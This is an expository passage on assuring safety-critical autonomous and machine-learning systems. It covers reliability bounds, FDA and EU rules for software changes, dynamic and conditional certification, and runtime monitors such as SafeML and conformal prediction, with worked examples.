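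The calculation starts with the assessor's confidence that the vehicle has no dangerous design fault. If that confidence is 92%, one safe year gives 95% confidence in five more safe years for a fleet of constant size. If the fleet has grown steadily from zero and keeps growing, the same evidence covers only about another year and a half, because a larger fleet completes the same number of trips sooner. A cautious operator who plans for a future period only one-fifth as long as the past record can start with 50% confidence.

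*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) similarly argues that flight tests need to justify only the first six months of service with a small fleet. Those months then provide evidence for the next six, with more aircraft.

Bishop and colleagues assume that the chance of an accident per trip stays the same, so neither the vehicle nor its use can change. This may be realistic for a self-driving truck in a mine, but it isn't for a consumer car with frequent updates. A company would have to show convincingly that each change left the car at least as safe. The method also cannot handle an accident, because an accident disproves the assumption that the vehicle has no dangerous fault.

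*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) considers an assessor who believes, but is not certain, that a new system is no worse than the old one. Suppose the old system fails once in 10,000 uses and the assessor is 99% confident that its replacement is no worse. In the worst case, the replacement's expected failure rate before any testing is about one in 100, because the remaining 1% of doubt allows for a system that fails every time. A few successful tests would rule out that extreme, but not smaller faults.

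Even certainty that the new system is no worse than the old one does not justify using the old system's prior distribution for it. In the airliner example, suppose an improvement reduces the bad models' accident rate from one in 100 flights to one in 10,000. After 1,000 safe flights, an assessor who kept the old distribution would calculate a risk of 1.5 in ten million, but the correct figure is about 9 in a million. The assessor's figure is too low because testing would have exposed the worse faults that make the old distribution look cautious.

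Zhao and colleagues calculated how much new driving a company needs when it moves a car to another city or replaces the car's software. The car has already driven 69 million miles without a death, enough to show with 95% confidence that it matches human drivers in its original setting:

| Confidence that the new city or software is no worse | Further miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
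| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

A doubt of only 1% adds 19 million miles to the distance the company must drive. At 80% confidence, the company needs more miles than it did in the first city, because the calculation for the new city doesn't include a separate 90% belief that the car meets its safety target there. If the company has evidence for such a belief, it should include it.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a car that moves from winter to summer driving. The assessor is 80% confident in advance that the car meets a strict safety target in each season, and 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter. For judging summer safety, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios then provide about as much evidence as 120 failure-free summer ones. More winter driving adds less and less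 evidence because it cannot remove the doubt about whether summer is as safe.

They based the 90% on difficult scenarios being less common in summer (9%) than in winter (14%). That supports the belief only if the difficult summer scenarios are no harder for the car than the winter ones. A car that copes well with rain might do much worse in low sun or around groups of cyclists. The method also assumes that the car itself stays the same, and the researchers leave software updates to future work.

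### Evidence about learned components

A learned component can make different kinds of error, and an operating record may not distinguish them. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) extended CBI to classifiers, such as a monitor that decides whether to stop a car's planned manoeuvre. In their invented example, the monitor makes 50,000 decisions, of which two are unnecessary interventions and two are missed dangers. A log that recorded only "four errors" would not show whether the monitor had intervened unnecessarily four times or missed four dangers. Salako and Muhammad found that even an assessor who tries to use such a log cautiously can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

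Better logs require difficult judgements, because when the monitor brakes and no accident follows, engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking, usually by simulation. Salako and Muhammad's model leaves out the uncertainty in these reconstructions. They also apply the calculation to one narrow set of conditions at a time, such as dry city streets in daylight with one software version, which leaves less evidence for each set.

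*CUBICS* (2026) likewise gives a machine-learning component a separate failure probability for each situation instead of one overall rate. For the shuttle, this would show that the evidence about snow is weak, but the operator would still have only 1,000 hours of operation in snow.

### Are the bounds too pessimistic?

Worst-case bounds can be much more pessimistic than any reasonable forecast. The shuttle reaches its bound of 1.5 failures in 1,000 hours only if it never fails in dry weather and fails every 333 hours in snow, which few engineers would expect.

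CBI can also give results that are hard to believe. Zhao and colleagues considered a car with one death on its record and a claim of about four deaths per billion miles. An ordinary Bayesian calculation that treated all failure rates as equally likely beforehand required 1.15 billion miles to support the claim, but CBI required 3.88 billion. CBI required more because a CBI calculation must allow for the possibility that a car which meets its target is almost perfect. Such a car would be very unlikely to cause even one death, so the death on record would be strong evidence that the car had not met the target.

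Bishop and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem. If an assessor is initially confident only that a system fails less than once in 1,000 uses, the worst-case prediction never improves on that rate, even after a billion safe uses. They call such a prediction neither useful nor credible, and recommend collecting other evidence, such as simulations and design checks, to support a stronger starting belief.

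Too much caution can also lead to deaths by delaying a safer system. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) notes that driverless cars might improve sooner and save more lives overall if companies released them earlier, although a serious crash could provoke a backlash that stopped the industry.

An assessor can make the bounds less pessimistic by adding assumptions, but those assumptions may take the place of a great deal of missing evidence. Suppose engineers assume that the shuttle's failure rate in snow is at most ten times its rate in dry weather. The bound in the colder city falls from 1.5 in 1,000 hours to about 1.5 in 10,000. To get the same improvement from driving alone, the operator would need about 9,000 more failure-free hours in snow. If the engineers have only a hunch that "ten times" is about right, they are in effect counting that hunch as 9,000 hours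 of evidence.

This assumption is hard to justify for a learned component, because engineers have no theory of how much worse an image classifier will perform in snow. Tests on a snowy track could support the assumption if the snow there resembled the snow in the city.

Some engineers reject failure probabilities for design faults because they think the numbers encourage self-deception. Littlewood and Strigini answered that a calculation showing weak grounds for confidence is useful, because the uncertainty exists whether or not anyone calculates it. This is a good reason to use the bounds when deciding how fast to expand, but it doesn't justify treating them as forecasts of how many accidents will happen.

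The pessimism also adds much less driving when the safety target is modest. For a farm or factory vehicle that must fail less than once in 1,000 miles, Zhao and colleagues found that fewer than 1,000 failure-free miles were enough if the assessor was already 90% confident that the vehicle failed less than once in 10,000 miles. A company could drive that distance again after every major change.

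## Can approval follow the system as it changes?

Makers of cancer-detection programs and delivery drones usually can't repeat all their tests after every update, though the maker of a farm vehicle may be able to. Medical regulators have therefore begun to approve some changes in advance. Some researchers want to go further and replace the single approval with a list of permitted uses that authorities lengthen or shorten as evidence comes in.

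### The US plan for changes to medical devices

A company that changes a medical device in the United States usually has to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. In December 2022, Congress created an exception in section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which lets a company include a predetermined change control plan in its application. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the company can make the planned changes without applying again. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* notes that the device must remain safe and effective.

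The FDA's guidance for AI devices, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024, reissued August 2025), divides a plan into three parts. In the description of modifications, the company lists each planned change and the performance the changed device should reach. In the modification protocol, it explains how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update, with pass marks fixed in advance. In the impact assessment, it weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests will control the risks.

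The FDA recommends a small number of specific changes that a company can test. Take an invented program that looks for lung disease in scans:

| Change | New application? |
|---|---|
| Retraining on more scans of the same kind, as planned | No |
| Accepting images from a new scanner, as planned | No |
| Planned retraining, but with fewer test patients than the protocol requires | Very likely |
| Lowering a pass mark in the plan | Generally yes |
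| Looking for heart disease as well | Yes |

If a retrained model misses its pass mark, the company has to record the failure and keep the old version in use. A company that departs from its plan risks seizure of the device or a court order.

Fibresolve, a program that helps doctors diagnose a lung-scarring disease called idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, has gone through such an update. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes the conditions. The new version had to meet the same targets as the original for sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease that it identifies) and specificity (the share without the disease that it clears). No patient's data could appear in both the training set and the test set. The developers also checked that results for subgroups of patients were not materially worse than with the previous version.

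Unlike the aviation authorities, the FDA does not require learning to stop before a product enters service. It will consider plans for software that updates itself or adapts differently to each hospital, and it suggests that companies set firm limits on such updates. But companies generally lock their models once they have approval, according to *AEGIS*, a proposal for supervising medical AI after release.

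### Could repeated updates lower the standard?

Approving updates in advance could allow a device to get worse gradually. Suppose a device detects 90% of cases, and its protocol allows each update to score up to two percentage points below the previous version. Five updates could lower its detection rate to 80% without any of them failing a test.

To address this, the FDA recommends that companies compare each new version with both the original and the version before it. With the same two-point margin, the comparison with the original sets a floor of 88%. The comparison with the previous version limits how much of an improvement a single update can undo. If one update raises detection to 95%, the next version can't score below 93%, although several small declines could still bring detection down to 88%.

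A similar rule applies to competitors. Many devices reach the US market because their makers show them to be substantially equivalent to an existing device. If the existing device has a change control plan, a competitor has to compare its product with the version the FDA reviewed, not one its maker later altered under the plan. The altered version can be used for comparison only after the FDA has cleared it in a further application.

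These safeguards depend on good test data. A program can keep passing a test on ten-year-old patient data while it does worse on today's patients, so the FDA wants companies to explain how they will add newer data or replace the old. A version that is too inaccurate can also pass by luck if a company tests enough of them. If each has a 5% chance of passing, and the company runs independent tests on twenty, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The guidance recommends keeping test data away from the people who train the model, but the company runs the tests and keeps the records itself, and the FDA doesn't review each update before release.

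### Few plans so far, and little monitoring

*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that only 28 (16.7%) of the 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024 had a change control plan, 15 of them in radiology. In a research letter covered by RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI enabled devices*, Patryk Dabek and colleagues studied devices from 2023 to 2025 and called the low use of these plans a "missed opportunity". Low use is weak evidence that the plans work badly, because the final guidance was not published until December 2024 and some manufacturers may not plan any updates. However, it does leave little experience from which to judge the plans.

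A plan also covers only changes that the company makes. If a hospital's patients change while the software stays the same, somebody has to notice the change. A company can name such a change in the data as a trigger for retraining, and the FDA expects companies to monitor devices that they update under a plan. But the FDA's database of adverse events can't capture gradual decline because, as *AEGIS* points out, it is not a reportable event. If a program goes from missing 10% of tumours to missing 15%, a doctor can't tell from any single missed tumour that the program has got worse.

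The FDA has started to address this gap. *From Bench to Bedside* describes draft guidance from 2025 that discusses monitoring plans to detect changes in the data and respond to safety problems after release. In September 2025 the agency also asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in use and what should trigger a closer review. Neither document requires companies to report a slow decline in a device's performance.

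### The EU's rules on change

The European Union's AI Act has a similar exception for planned changes. A system that the Act classes as high-risk must pass a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements, before its developer can sell it. An independent body does the check for some systems, and the developer does it for others.

*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the developer did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Changes that the developer describes in advance and documents for the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications. The Act explicitly applies this exception to systems that continue to learn after release.

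If the developer of the sepsis alarm had documented a plan to retrain it every three months, retraining would not require a new assessment. The alarm only prompts a nurse to check on a patient, so letting it order antibiotics directly would require a new assessment if the developer had not planned for this. A hospital that made such a change itself would take on the developer's legal obligations.

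The Act does not specify how detailed the advance description has to be. "Periodic retraining on new hospital data" might be enough, or the developer might have to commit to specific data sources, a schedule and pass marks. The Act's concept of a substantial modification also has no direct equivalent in EU medical device law, so a company may have to judge the same update by two different tests.

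A change in the surroundings, however harmful, is not a modification of the system, so the arrival of Covid-19 patients in a hospital would not trigger a new assessment. The Act deals with such changes through post-market monitoring. Article 72 requires developers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life and check whether the system still meets the requirements. This duty goes further than US adverse event reporting because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing a particular incident.

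In July 2026 the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems in an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus. According to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring. *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes a 12-month delay for products that already fall under EU safety law, including many medical devices, which moves their date to 2 August 2028. Most systems already on the market by then will come under the rules only if their design changes significantly. This gives developers a reason to leave old models as they are, even when an update would help.

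The Act mostly does not apply directly to cars and aircraft, whose own safety laws will incorporate its requirements later. The Omnibus moved machinery into the same group, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains. The Act does not cover military systems at all.

### Approval as a list that can change

The FDA and the EU approve a product and then allow some changes to it. In *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems*, Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues (2022) proposed making the approval itself changeable. An authority would approve a system for specific uses in specific contexts. For example, a drone might be allowed to deliver parcels in suburbs but not in city centres. The authority could add combinations of use and context as evidence accumulates and remove them if the system performs badly.

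California's regulator did something similar when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways but let them continue on city streets. Dynamic certification would make such decisions a routine part of approval rather than an emergency response. It would also bring testing into the system's design.

Engineers start with a four-part model of the system: its components, the contexts it should work in, the behaviour that counts as success in each, and the variations in its surroundings that it should tolerate. They can revise any part during three stages of testing.

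Early-phase testing takes place in a laboratory or on a computer, often before the system exists. Engineers check that the components do what they should and look for problems while the design is still cheap to change.

In transitional testing, testers try the system in the real world under close control, for example in an industrial park with little traffic. They deliberately put it in difficult situations to find where it fails. This stage should show where to set the boundary of the permitted contexts, whereas a normal acceptance test shows whether a system passes.

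In confirmatory testing, real customers use the system under supervision in the permitted contexts, while engineers check whether it is reliable and does what people want. A drone might deliver every parcel safely but hover outside bedroom windows while it waits. Its software would be working as designed, but its designers would have defined success wrongly.

The stages don't have to follow a fixed order. Engineers can return to the computer model after a surprise during supervised use. A later paper, *Navigating the sociotechnical labyrinth* (Bakirtzis, Aler Tubella and colleagues, 2024), gives the example of a drone that is first allowed to fly in rural areas by day, and later gains permission for busier areas or for night flights.

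### The delivery drone

Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues illustrated the early phase with a drone that delivers a parcel while a delivery robot moves around on the ground. The drone may fly only while it has a wireless connection. If it loses the connection, it has to land where it is, and it might land on the robot or block the robot's path.

The model is a grid in which each square stands for a road intersection. The robot moves at random. Two probabilities describe the connection:

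- $p_1$ is the chance that the flying drone loses its connection and has to land.
- $p_2$ is the chance that the grounded drone regains its connection and can take off again.

The drone has to satisfy the requirement

$$\varphi=\neg\,\text{Crash}\;\;\mathsf{U}\;\;\text{Goal},$$

which means "no crash until the drone reaches its goal". A crash occurs whenever the landed drone and the robot are in the same square. For various values of $p_1$ and $p_2$, a program called Storm finds the strategy most likely to satisfy the requirement and calculates its chance of success.

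At first the designers don't know either probability. They might assume that both depend on signal strength and are therefore equal. Under that assumption, the drone succeeds at least about 93% of the time.

That assumption is doubtful because a weak signal should make the connection easier to lose and harder to regain. A grounded drone waits $1/p_2$ steps on average before it can take off. If both probabilities are 0.5, it waits two steps. If $p_1$ is 0.5 but $p_2$ is 0.1, it waits ten, which gives the robot five times as long to run into it. Assuming that the two probabilities are equal leaves out the long waits that make a weak signal dangerous.

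In the researchers' account, later tests show that the two probabilities differ, so the designers calculate the success rate for each combination of values. They might set a limit for safe use, such as $p_1\le 0.15$. The drone might meet this limit in suburbs but not in a city, where concrete buildings block the signal. The company could fit a better radio, put up more signal towers, or use flat roofs as landing zones that the robot can't reach. With the landing zones, the drone would cross a street only when it was safe, and would succeed whatever the values of $p_1$ and $p_2$. But it might wait on a roof for so long that the designers would have to add its battery to the model.

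These results come from a grid model, with no real flights, and the figures are not suitable as safety targets for a real drone. A company with a 93% success rate and 1,000 deliveries a day could have 70 failures a day. Even at the limit of 0.15, a drone on a ten-step route would lose its connection at least once on about 80% of flights. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) explains that a mathematical guarantee of this kind applies to the model and not to the actual system. For example, a proof that assumes a robot moves randomly does not cover a real robot that tends to stop beside parked drones.

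### Telling one context from another

As with the minefield detector, a list of permitted contexts is useful only if people can tell which context they are in. The limit on $p_1$ helps because it replaces broad names such as "suburb" and "city" with something an operator can measure.

Measuring $p_1$ is also much faster than waiting for crashes. If a drone completes 19 steps in a neighbourhood without losing its connection, the operator can be 95% confident that $p_1$ is below 0.15, provided the steps are independent. In practice they often aren't, since the connection may fail every time the drone passes behind the same building. The operator would therefore have to sample many streets and times of day. This might take days, whereas estimating a low crash rate directly could take years.

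This works only if the designers know which quantity to limit. Designers of a learned component often don't, whereas radio engineers know why a drone loses its connection.

### Who bears the risk of learning?

Confirmatory testing may turn members of the public into test subjects. Bakirtzis and colleagues compare their proposal to drug approval, in which a new drug first reaches a small group under close supervision and then a wider one. Unlike people in a drug trial, though, pedestrians below a drone haven't agreed to take part. The EU has widened the range of high-risk products that developers may test in real-world conditions, and the AI Act generally requires informed consent from the participants. Although a hospital can ask a patient for consent, a drone company can't ask everyone who might walk down a street.

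In 2024, Bakirtzis and colleagues acknowledged that regulation may at first fail to prevent catastrophic losses. They also rejected "deploy and monitor" as a recipe for repeated failures, so they want engineers to look for weaknesses in controlled places first. Conventional approval does not prevent all failures either, as when Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes. The case for dynamic certification is therefore strongest where early use can be small, a person can step in, and a likely failure is minor, which describes a pavement robot moving at walking pace much better than an airliner.

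Another weakness of the comparison with drugs is that limits on use are easier to enforce for drones. US doctors may prescribe an approved drug for uses that the FDA never approved, but a company can program its drones not to leave a permitted area.

### Small steps and few inspectors

Dynamic certification could also weaken standards through a series of small extensions. An authority might allow a drone to fly in the countryside by day, then at dusk, then in suburbs at dusk, and eventually in a city at night. Small doubts add up over these steps. If an authority is 95% confident at each of five steps that the new context is no more dangerous than the last, and the doubts are independent, it can be only about 77% confident that all five judgements were right. Companies will also press for extensions more often than for restrictions, because extensions bring in money.

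As in the FDA's comparison with the original device, the authority should keep the required level of safety fixed. It should demand direct evidence that the system meets that level in each new context, rather than ask only whether the context resembles the previous one. The drone model allows this because the requirement $\varphi$ stays the same while the permitted contexts change.

Direct evidence means more work for regulators. If ten drone companies each have 30 permitted pairs and update their software four times a year, an authority that rechecks every pair after every update must make 1,200 decisions a year. It could recheck only the pairs that an update might affect, as aviation engineers do when they analyse the impact of a change. It could also approve the company's testing method in advance, as the FDA does, but it would then know less about each version.

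Authorities already struggle with simpler schemes. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the text of the Digital Omnibus, cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities and assessment procedures among the reasons for its changes. It also calls on the European Commission to give its AI Office enough permanent staff with technical expertise. Bakirtzis and colleagues assume that regulators or other independent experts can recognise good behaviour and enforce it, but warn that dynamic certification could become a mere checklist without better measurement methods.

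### Certificates that depend on conditions

In *Rethinking Certification for Higher Trust and Ethical Safeguarding of Autonomous Systems*, Kusnirakova and Buhnova considered certification for self-driving cars that have to work together. They criticised existing schemes for taking too little account of software changes, cooperation between vehicles and ethical behaviour. They outlined a broader certification process but left its development to later work. The outline shares the aim of dynamic certification but has no worked model like the drone's, so it is harder to test. Their point about cooperation is important, though, because the drone's designers treated the robot as an obstacle that moves at random, when in practice the two machines might exchange information.

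Daniel Schneider and Mario Trapp, then at the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering in Germany, had already developed conditional safety certificates to let machines do this safely. The certificates are for systems that connect to one another in use, such as a tractor and a baler from different manufacturers. The baler can send the tractor commands to slow down or stop, but neither manufacturer can test its machine with every machine it might connect to.

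A conditional certificate contains several guarantees, each with its own conditions. Some conditions require a guarantee from another machine, such as that it will stop within a certain time. Others are facts the certified machine has to check itself. Engineers work out the guarantees and conditions in advance, and an assessor can review them before the machine goes on sale. When the machine is in use, a computer checks which conditions hold and selects the best guarantee available.

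The delivery drone could have a certificate like this:

| Conditions during the flight | What the drone may do |
|---|---|
| The network guarantees that $p_1\le 0.15$, and the drone measures a strong signal | Fly over streets |
| The drone measures a strong signal, but the network gives no guarantee | Fly only between landing roofs |
| The signal is weak | Land on the nearest safe roof, or stay there |

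If the network withdrew its guarantee, the drone could switch to the second row within seconds, without waiting for an authority. This makes conditional certificates much faster than dynamic certification, but they can't permit anything the engineers didn't plan for. If tests later showed flying over streets was safe with a weaker signal, the engineers would have to change the certificate and have it assessed again. The two methods could work together, with the authority revising the table every few months and the drone choosing a row during each flight.

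The certificate is only as reliable as the checks behind it. A drone can measure its signal strength with a cheap receiver, but no comparable instrument can predict when a pedestrian detector will miss someone.

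## Can a system detect that it has left its tested conditions?

Engineers look for indirect signs that a learned component is about to make a mistake. A runtime monitor checks, while the system runs, whether the system or its surroundings remain within set limits. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds. The first checks stated conditions, such as visibility or speed. The second tests whether inputs resemble the training data. The third checks the model itself for signs of trouble, often by estimating how uncertain its output is.

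### Checking stated conditions

An ODD monitor compares measurements with the limits of the operational design domain. Dario and colleagues built one for software that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The aircraft has to be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles away, no more than 4 degrees to either side of the approach path, and tilted no more than 10 degrees to either side. GPS and motion sensors can supply these figures. Because the monitor only has to compare numbers, engineers can verify it by conventional methods.

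The monitor can check only what the aircraft measures. This ODD also excludes fog and rain, but the images came without weather data, so the monitor could not check for either. By the same check, only 64% of the training images were inside the ODD.

A monitor can also respond in stages. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that inspects a nuclear storage site and has two radiation limits. Above the lower limit it slows down, and above the higher one it stops and waits for someone to retrieve it.

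### Comparing inputs with the training data

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection looks for inputs unlike those in the training data. For the runway images, Dario and colleagues measured brightness, colour saturation, the amount of edges and entropy (roughly, how varied the pixels are). The monitor rejected any image with at least one property outside its usual range in the training images.

SafeML, a method that Aslansefat, Sorokos and colleagues (2020), in *SafeML*, introduced, compares a batch of inputs with the training data:

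1. Before deployment, engineers record how each input feature is distributed in trusted training data.
2. In use, the monitor collects new inputs until it has enough for a comparison.
3. It calculates the statistical distance between the two distributions.
4. If the distance is small, the system continues. If it is large, the system switches to another method or alerts a person.

One such distance is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. Write $F_{\text{train}}(x)$ for the share of training values at or below $x$, and $F_{\text{new}}(x)$ for the same share among the new values. The distance is the largest gap between them:

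$$D=\max_x\left|F_{\text{train}}(x)-F_{\text{new}}(x)\right|.$$

Suppose 10% of training images have a brightness of 60 or less, but 55% of the last 100 images do. Then $D$ is at least 0.45.

The distance that signals a change depends on the batch size. If nothing has changed, $n$ independent inputs give a distance above about $1.36/\sqrt{n}$ only 5% of the time. That limit is 0.136 for 100 images and 0.0136 for 10,000, so a small batch can miss a real change, while a large one can flag a trivial one. Collecting the batch also takes time. At ten images a second, a car travelling at 100 kilometres per hour covers about 280 metres while it collects 100 images. SafeML is therefore better suited to detecting nightfall or an ageing sensor than a single strange object on the road.

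Aslansefat and colleagues also used the distances to estimate a classifier's accuracy without knowing the right answers. In one artificial dataset, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov version overestimated the accuracy of a simple linear classifier, giving 77% when the accuracy in the worst of ten test rounds was 51%. It underestimated the accuracy of four better classifiers by four to seven points.

*Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (2025) reports that researchers have since applied SafeML to driving, robotics and wind turbine inspection, and that a German specification on uncertainty in machine learning cites it. *Keep your Distance* (2022) addresses how to choose the batch size and the distance threshold for triggering an alarm, but *Q-SafeML* (2025) still lists the choice of threshold as a challenge. Even with a good threshold, an alarm shows only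 that the inputs have changed, which, as *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026) points out, does not establish that the change is harmful.

### Estimating the model's own uncertainty

The simplest uncertainty monitor rejects outputs with low confidence scores. This fails when a wrong output has a high score. Conformal prediction instead uses the model's past errors to put a range around each new prediction.

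Suppose a model estimates how far an aircraft is from the runway's centreline. Engineers run it on 99 images not used in training, measure its error on each and sort the errors by size. The 90th smallest is 1.2 metres, so they give each new estimate a range of 1.2 metres either side. If a new image comes from the same distribution as the 99, its error is equally likely to rank anywhere among all 100 errors. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the range contains the true position.

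In general, engineers choose an acceptable miss rate $\alpha$, here 10%, and the method produces a set $C(X)$ of possible answers for an input $X$ so that the true answer $Y$ satisfies

$$P\big(Y\in C(X)\big)\ge 1-\alpha.$$

Coverage is the share of cases in which the set contains the true answer. For a classifier, the set contains labels, and if it includes both "pedestrian" and "cyclist", a monitor can treat the result as uncertain and slow the car. The coverage guarantee holds for any model, though a poor one produces wide ranges or long lists of labels.

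The guarantee is an average, so it has the same weakness as an overall accuracy requirement. If 80% of images are clear and 20% are foggy, coverage of 98% on clear images and 58% on foggy ones still gives 90% overall.

It also requires the old and new cases to be exchangeable (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025, *WATCH*), meaning that shuffling their order would make no statistical difference. They are not exchangeable if conditions have changed in the meantime.

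### What distribution shift does to the guarantee

If low sun doubles the centreline model's errors, the range stays at 1.2 metres, so it contains the true position only where the error would previously have been below 0.6 metres. The method still labels its ranges "90%", and nothing in them shows that the label is wrong.

*Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) reports this failure. Coverage met its target on images from the same distribution but not after a shift in distribution. A change in how common each diagnosis is can also break the coverage guarantee.

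Eniolade (2026), in *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, trained five models to recognise chronic kidney disease in patients from a hospital in India, then applied them to 97 patients in Boston. Against a target of 90%, coverage was 80% to 98% on the Indian test data and 21% to 25% in Boston. One model gave exactly one label to each Boston patient, which a monitor would register as complete certainty, but only 24% of those labels were right. Since 24% of the patients had the disease, the model may have labelled everyone as ill.

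This test was deliberately harsh. Seven of the 24 inputs were missing from the Boston records, so Eniolade filled them with typical values from the Indian data. The result shows how badly the guarantee can fail, but it doesn't measure the typical failure.

Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, studied a naturally occurring shift using eight models for supply-chain decisions. The models were trained on data from before February 2020 and tested on data from after July 2020. Their coverage fell by 0.1 to 77.1 percentage points. Standard tests for distribution shift flagged all eight cases, but the results hardly correlated with how much coverage each model lost.

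Lee found a better warning sign in the models themselves, which tended to lose the most coverage when they depended heavily on one input. One model lost only 0.1 points, though, despite getting 43% of its predictive weight from a single input. The relationship was strong for one family of decision-tree models but weak for random forests and neural networks, so engineers can't yet use it as a general test.

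Some versions of conformal prediction allow for shift. Weighted versions give more influence to old cases that resemble the new ones, but they need old cases that are similar enough. Robust versions widen the ranges in advance to cover any shift up to a stated size. Adaptive versions adjust the ranges as errors come in. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) compares robust and adaptive versions for safety monitoring and notes that adaptive ones can handle any shift, but with a slightly weaker guarantee. Adaptive versions also need data on the true outcomes, and their ranges can become too wide to be useful. In Lee's tests, adaptation restored average coverage but made the predictions substantially less informative.

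### An unfamiliar input is not the same as a wrong output

A model can be right about an image unlike any in its training data and wrong about one that resembles that data. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argued in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that engineers should judge monitors by whether they catch the model's wrong outputs, rather than by whether they recognise unfamiliar inputs.

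One example is a network that sorts small photographs into categories such as cats, ships and trucks. It was right about 94% of the time on the original photographs and 80% of the time after the researchers brightened them. A monitor that rejected every brightened photograph would lose four correct answers for every wrong one it stopped. Brightening the photographs further reduced accuracy to 38%, at which point rejecting them all would make more sense. A monitor that measures only unfamiliarity can't distinguish these two cases.

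Guérin and colleagues then asked how much a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would help. They could simulate one because they knew which images came from outside the original datasets. They tested two types of network on 27 sets of unfamiliar images, which included new kinds of object, changes such as blur, and images altered to deceive the network. On new kinds of object, the perfect detector still missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most tests. It missed more on the other two kinds of image, because the networks also made mistakes on ordinary images.

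Comparing monitors by how well they detect unfamiliar inputs can also lead engineers to choose the wrong one. When researchers ranked six real monitors, the order depended on whether they scored them on detecting unfamiliar inputs or actual errors.

### Three monitors on the same runway images

Dario and colleagues measured both the errors their monitors stopped and the correct outputs they rejected. The third monitor examined values inside the network, just before its output, and rejected an image if those values fell outside the range for correct detections. The test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that were not in the network's training data. The network made an error on 20.2% of these images.

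| Monitor | Images with errors it missed | Correct results it rejected | Share of its rejections that were errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated conditions (ODD) | 15.6% | 15.9% | 22% |
| Unfamiliar inputs (OOD) | 16.1% | 15.0% | 21% |
| Values inside the network | 16.2% | 6.6% | 38% |
| All three together | 10.5% | 31.1% | 24% |

The middle two columns give percentages of all images, and the last column follows from the researchers' figures. Together the monitors stopped nearly half the errors but rejected 41% of the images. Rejecting that many at random would have stopped about 40% of the errors. Of the accepted images, 17.7% had errors, compared with 20.2% without any monitor. The monitor inside the network stopped many more errors per rejected image than either of the other two.

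The result changed when the researchers corrupted the images. Under the heaviest random noise, the network was wrong on 82% of images. The OOD monitor caught all of those errors, while the monitor inside the network caught only about one in seventeen. In the thickest artificial fog, the OOD monitor missed almost no errors but rejected about 95% of all images, most of which the network had handled correctly.

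These tests support using more than one kind of monitor, because the monitor that worked best on ordinary images was nearly useless in heavy noise. Dario and colleagues concluded that these simple monitors left the system available too little of the time for safety-critical use. More advanced OOD methods might do better, and real fog might differ from the artificial kind.

### Why most alarms can be false

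In normal operation, dangerous conditions may be much rarer than errors were in the runway test, which makes false alarms a bigger problem. Suppose one camera frame in 1,000 is outside the tested conditions. A monitor catches 95% of these frames and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Of 100,000 frames, 100 are outside the tested conditions, and the monitor flags 95 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the other 99,900. The share of its alarms that are right is

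$$\frac{95}{95+4{,}995}\approx 1.9\%.$$

At ten frames a second, this monitor would raise a false alarm about every two seconds. For half its alarms to be correct, its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to just under 0.1%. But on a foggy day when half the frames are outside the tested conditions, 95% of its alarms would be correct without any change to the monitor.

One remedy is to wait for three flagged frames in a row before raising an alarm. If the monitor's mistakes were independent, it would flag all three frames in one of every 8,000 ordinary groups of three, and in 86% of groups outside the tested conditions. If one group in 1,000 is outside them, about 87% of alarms would be correct. But mistakes on neighbouring frames usually aren't independent. A shadow that triggers a false alarm in one frame will probably still be there in the next two.

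Prinster and colleagues' WATCH method limits false alarms over the whole period of use instead of frame by frame. It works like a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets that each new error will be unusual compared with earlier ones. If nothing has changed, the gambler has no advantage and the chance of ever reaching $c$ units is at most $1/c$, so an alarm set to go off at 100 units has at most a 1% chance of ever doing so.

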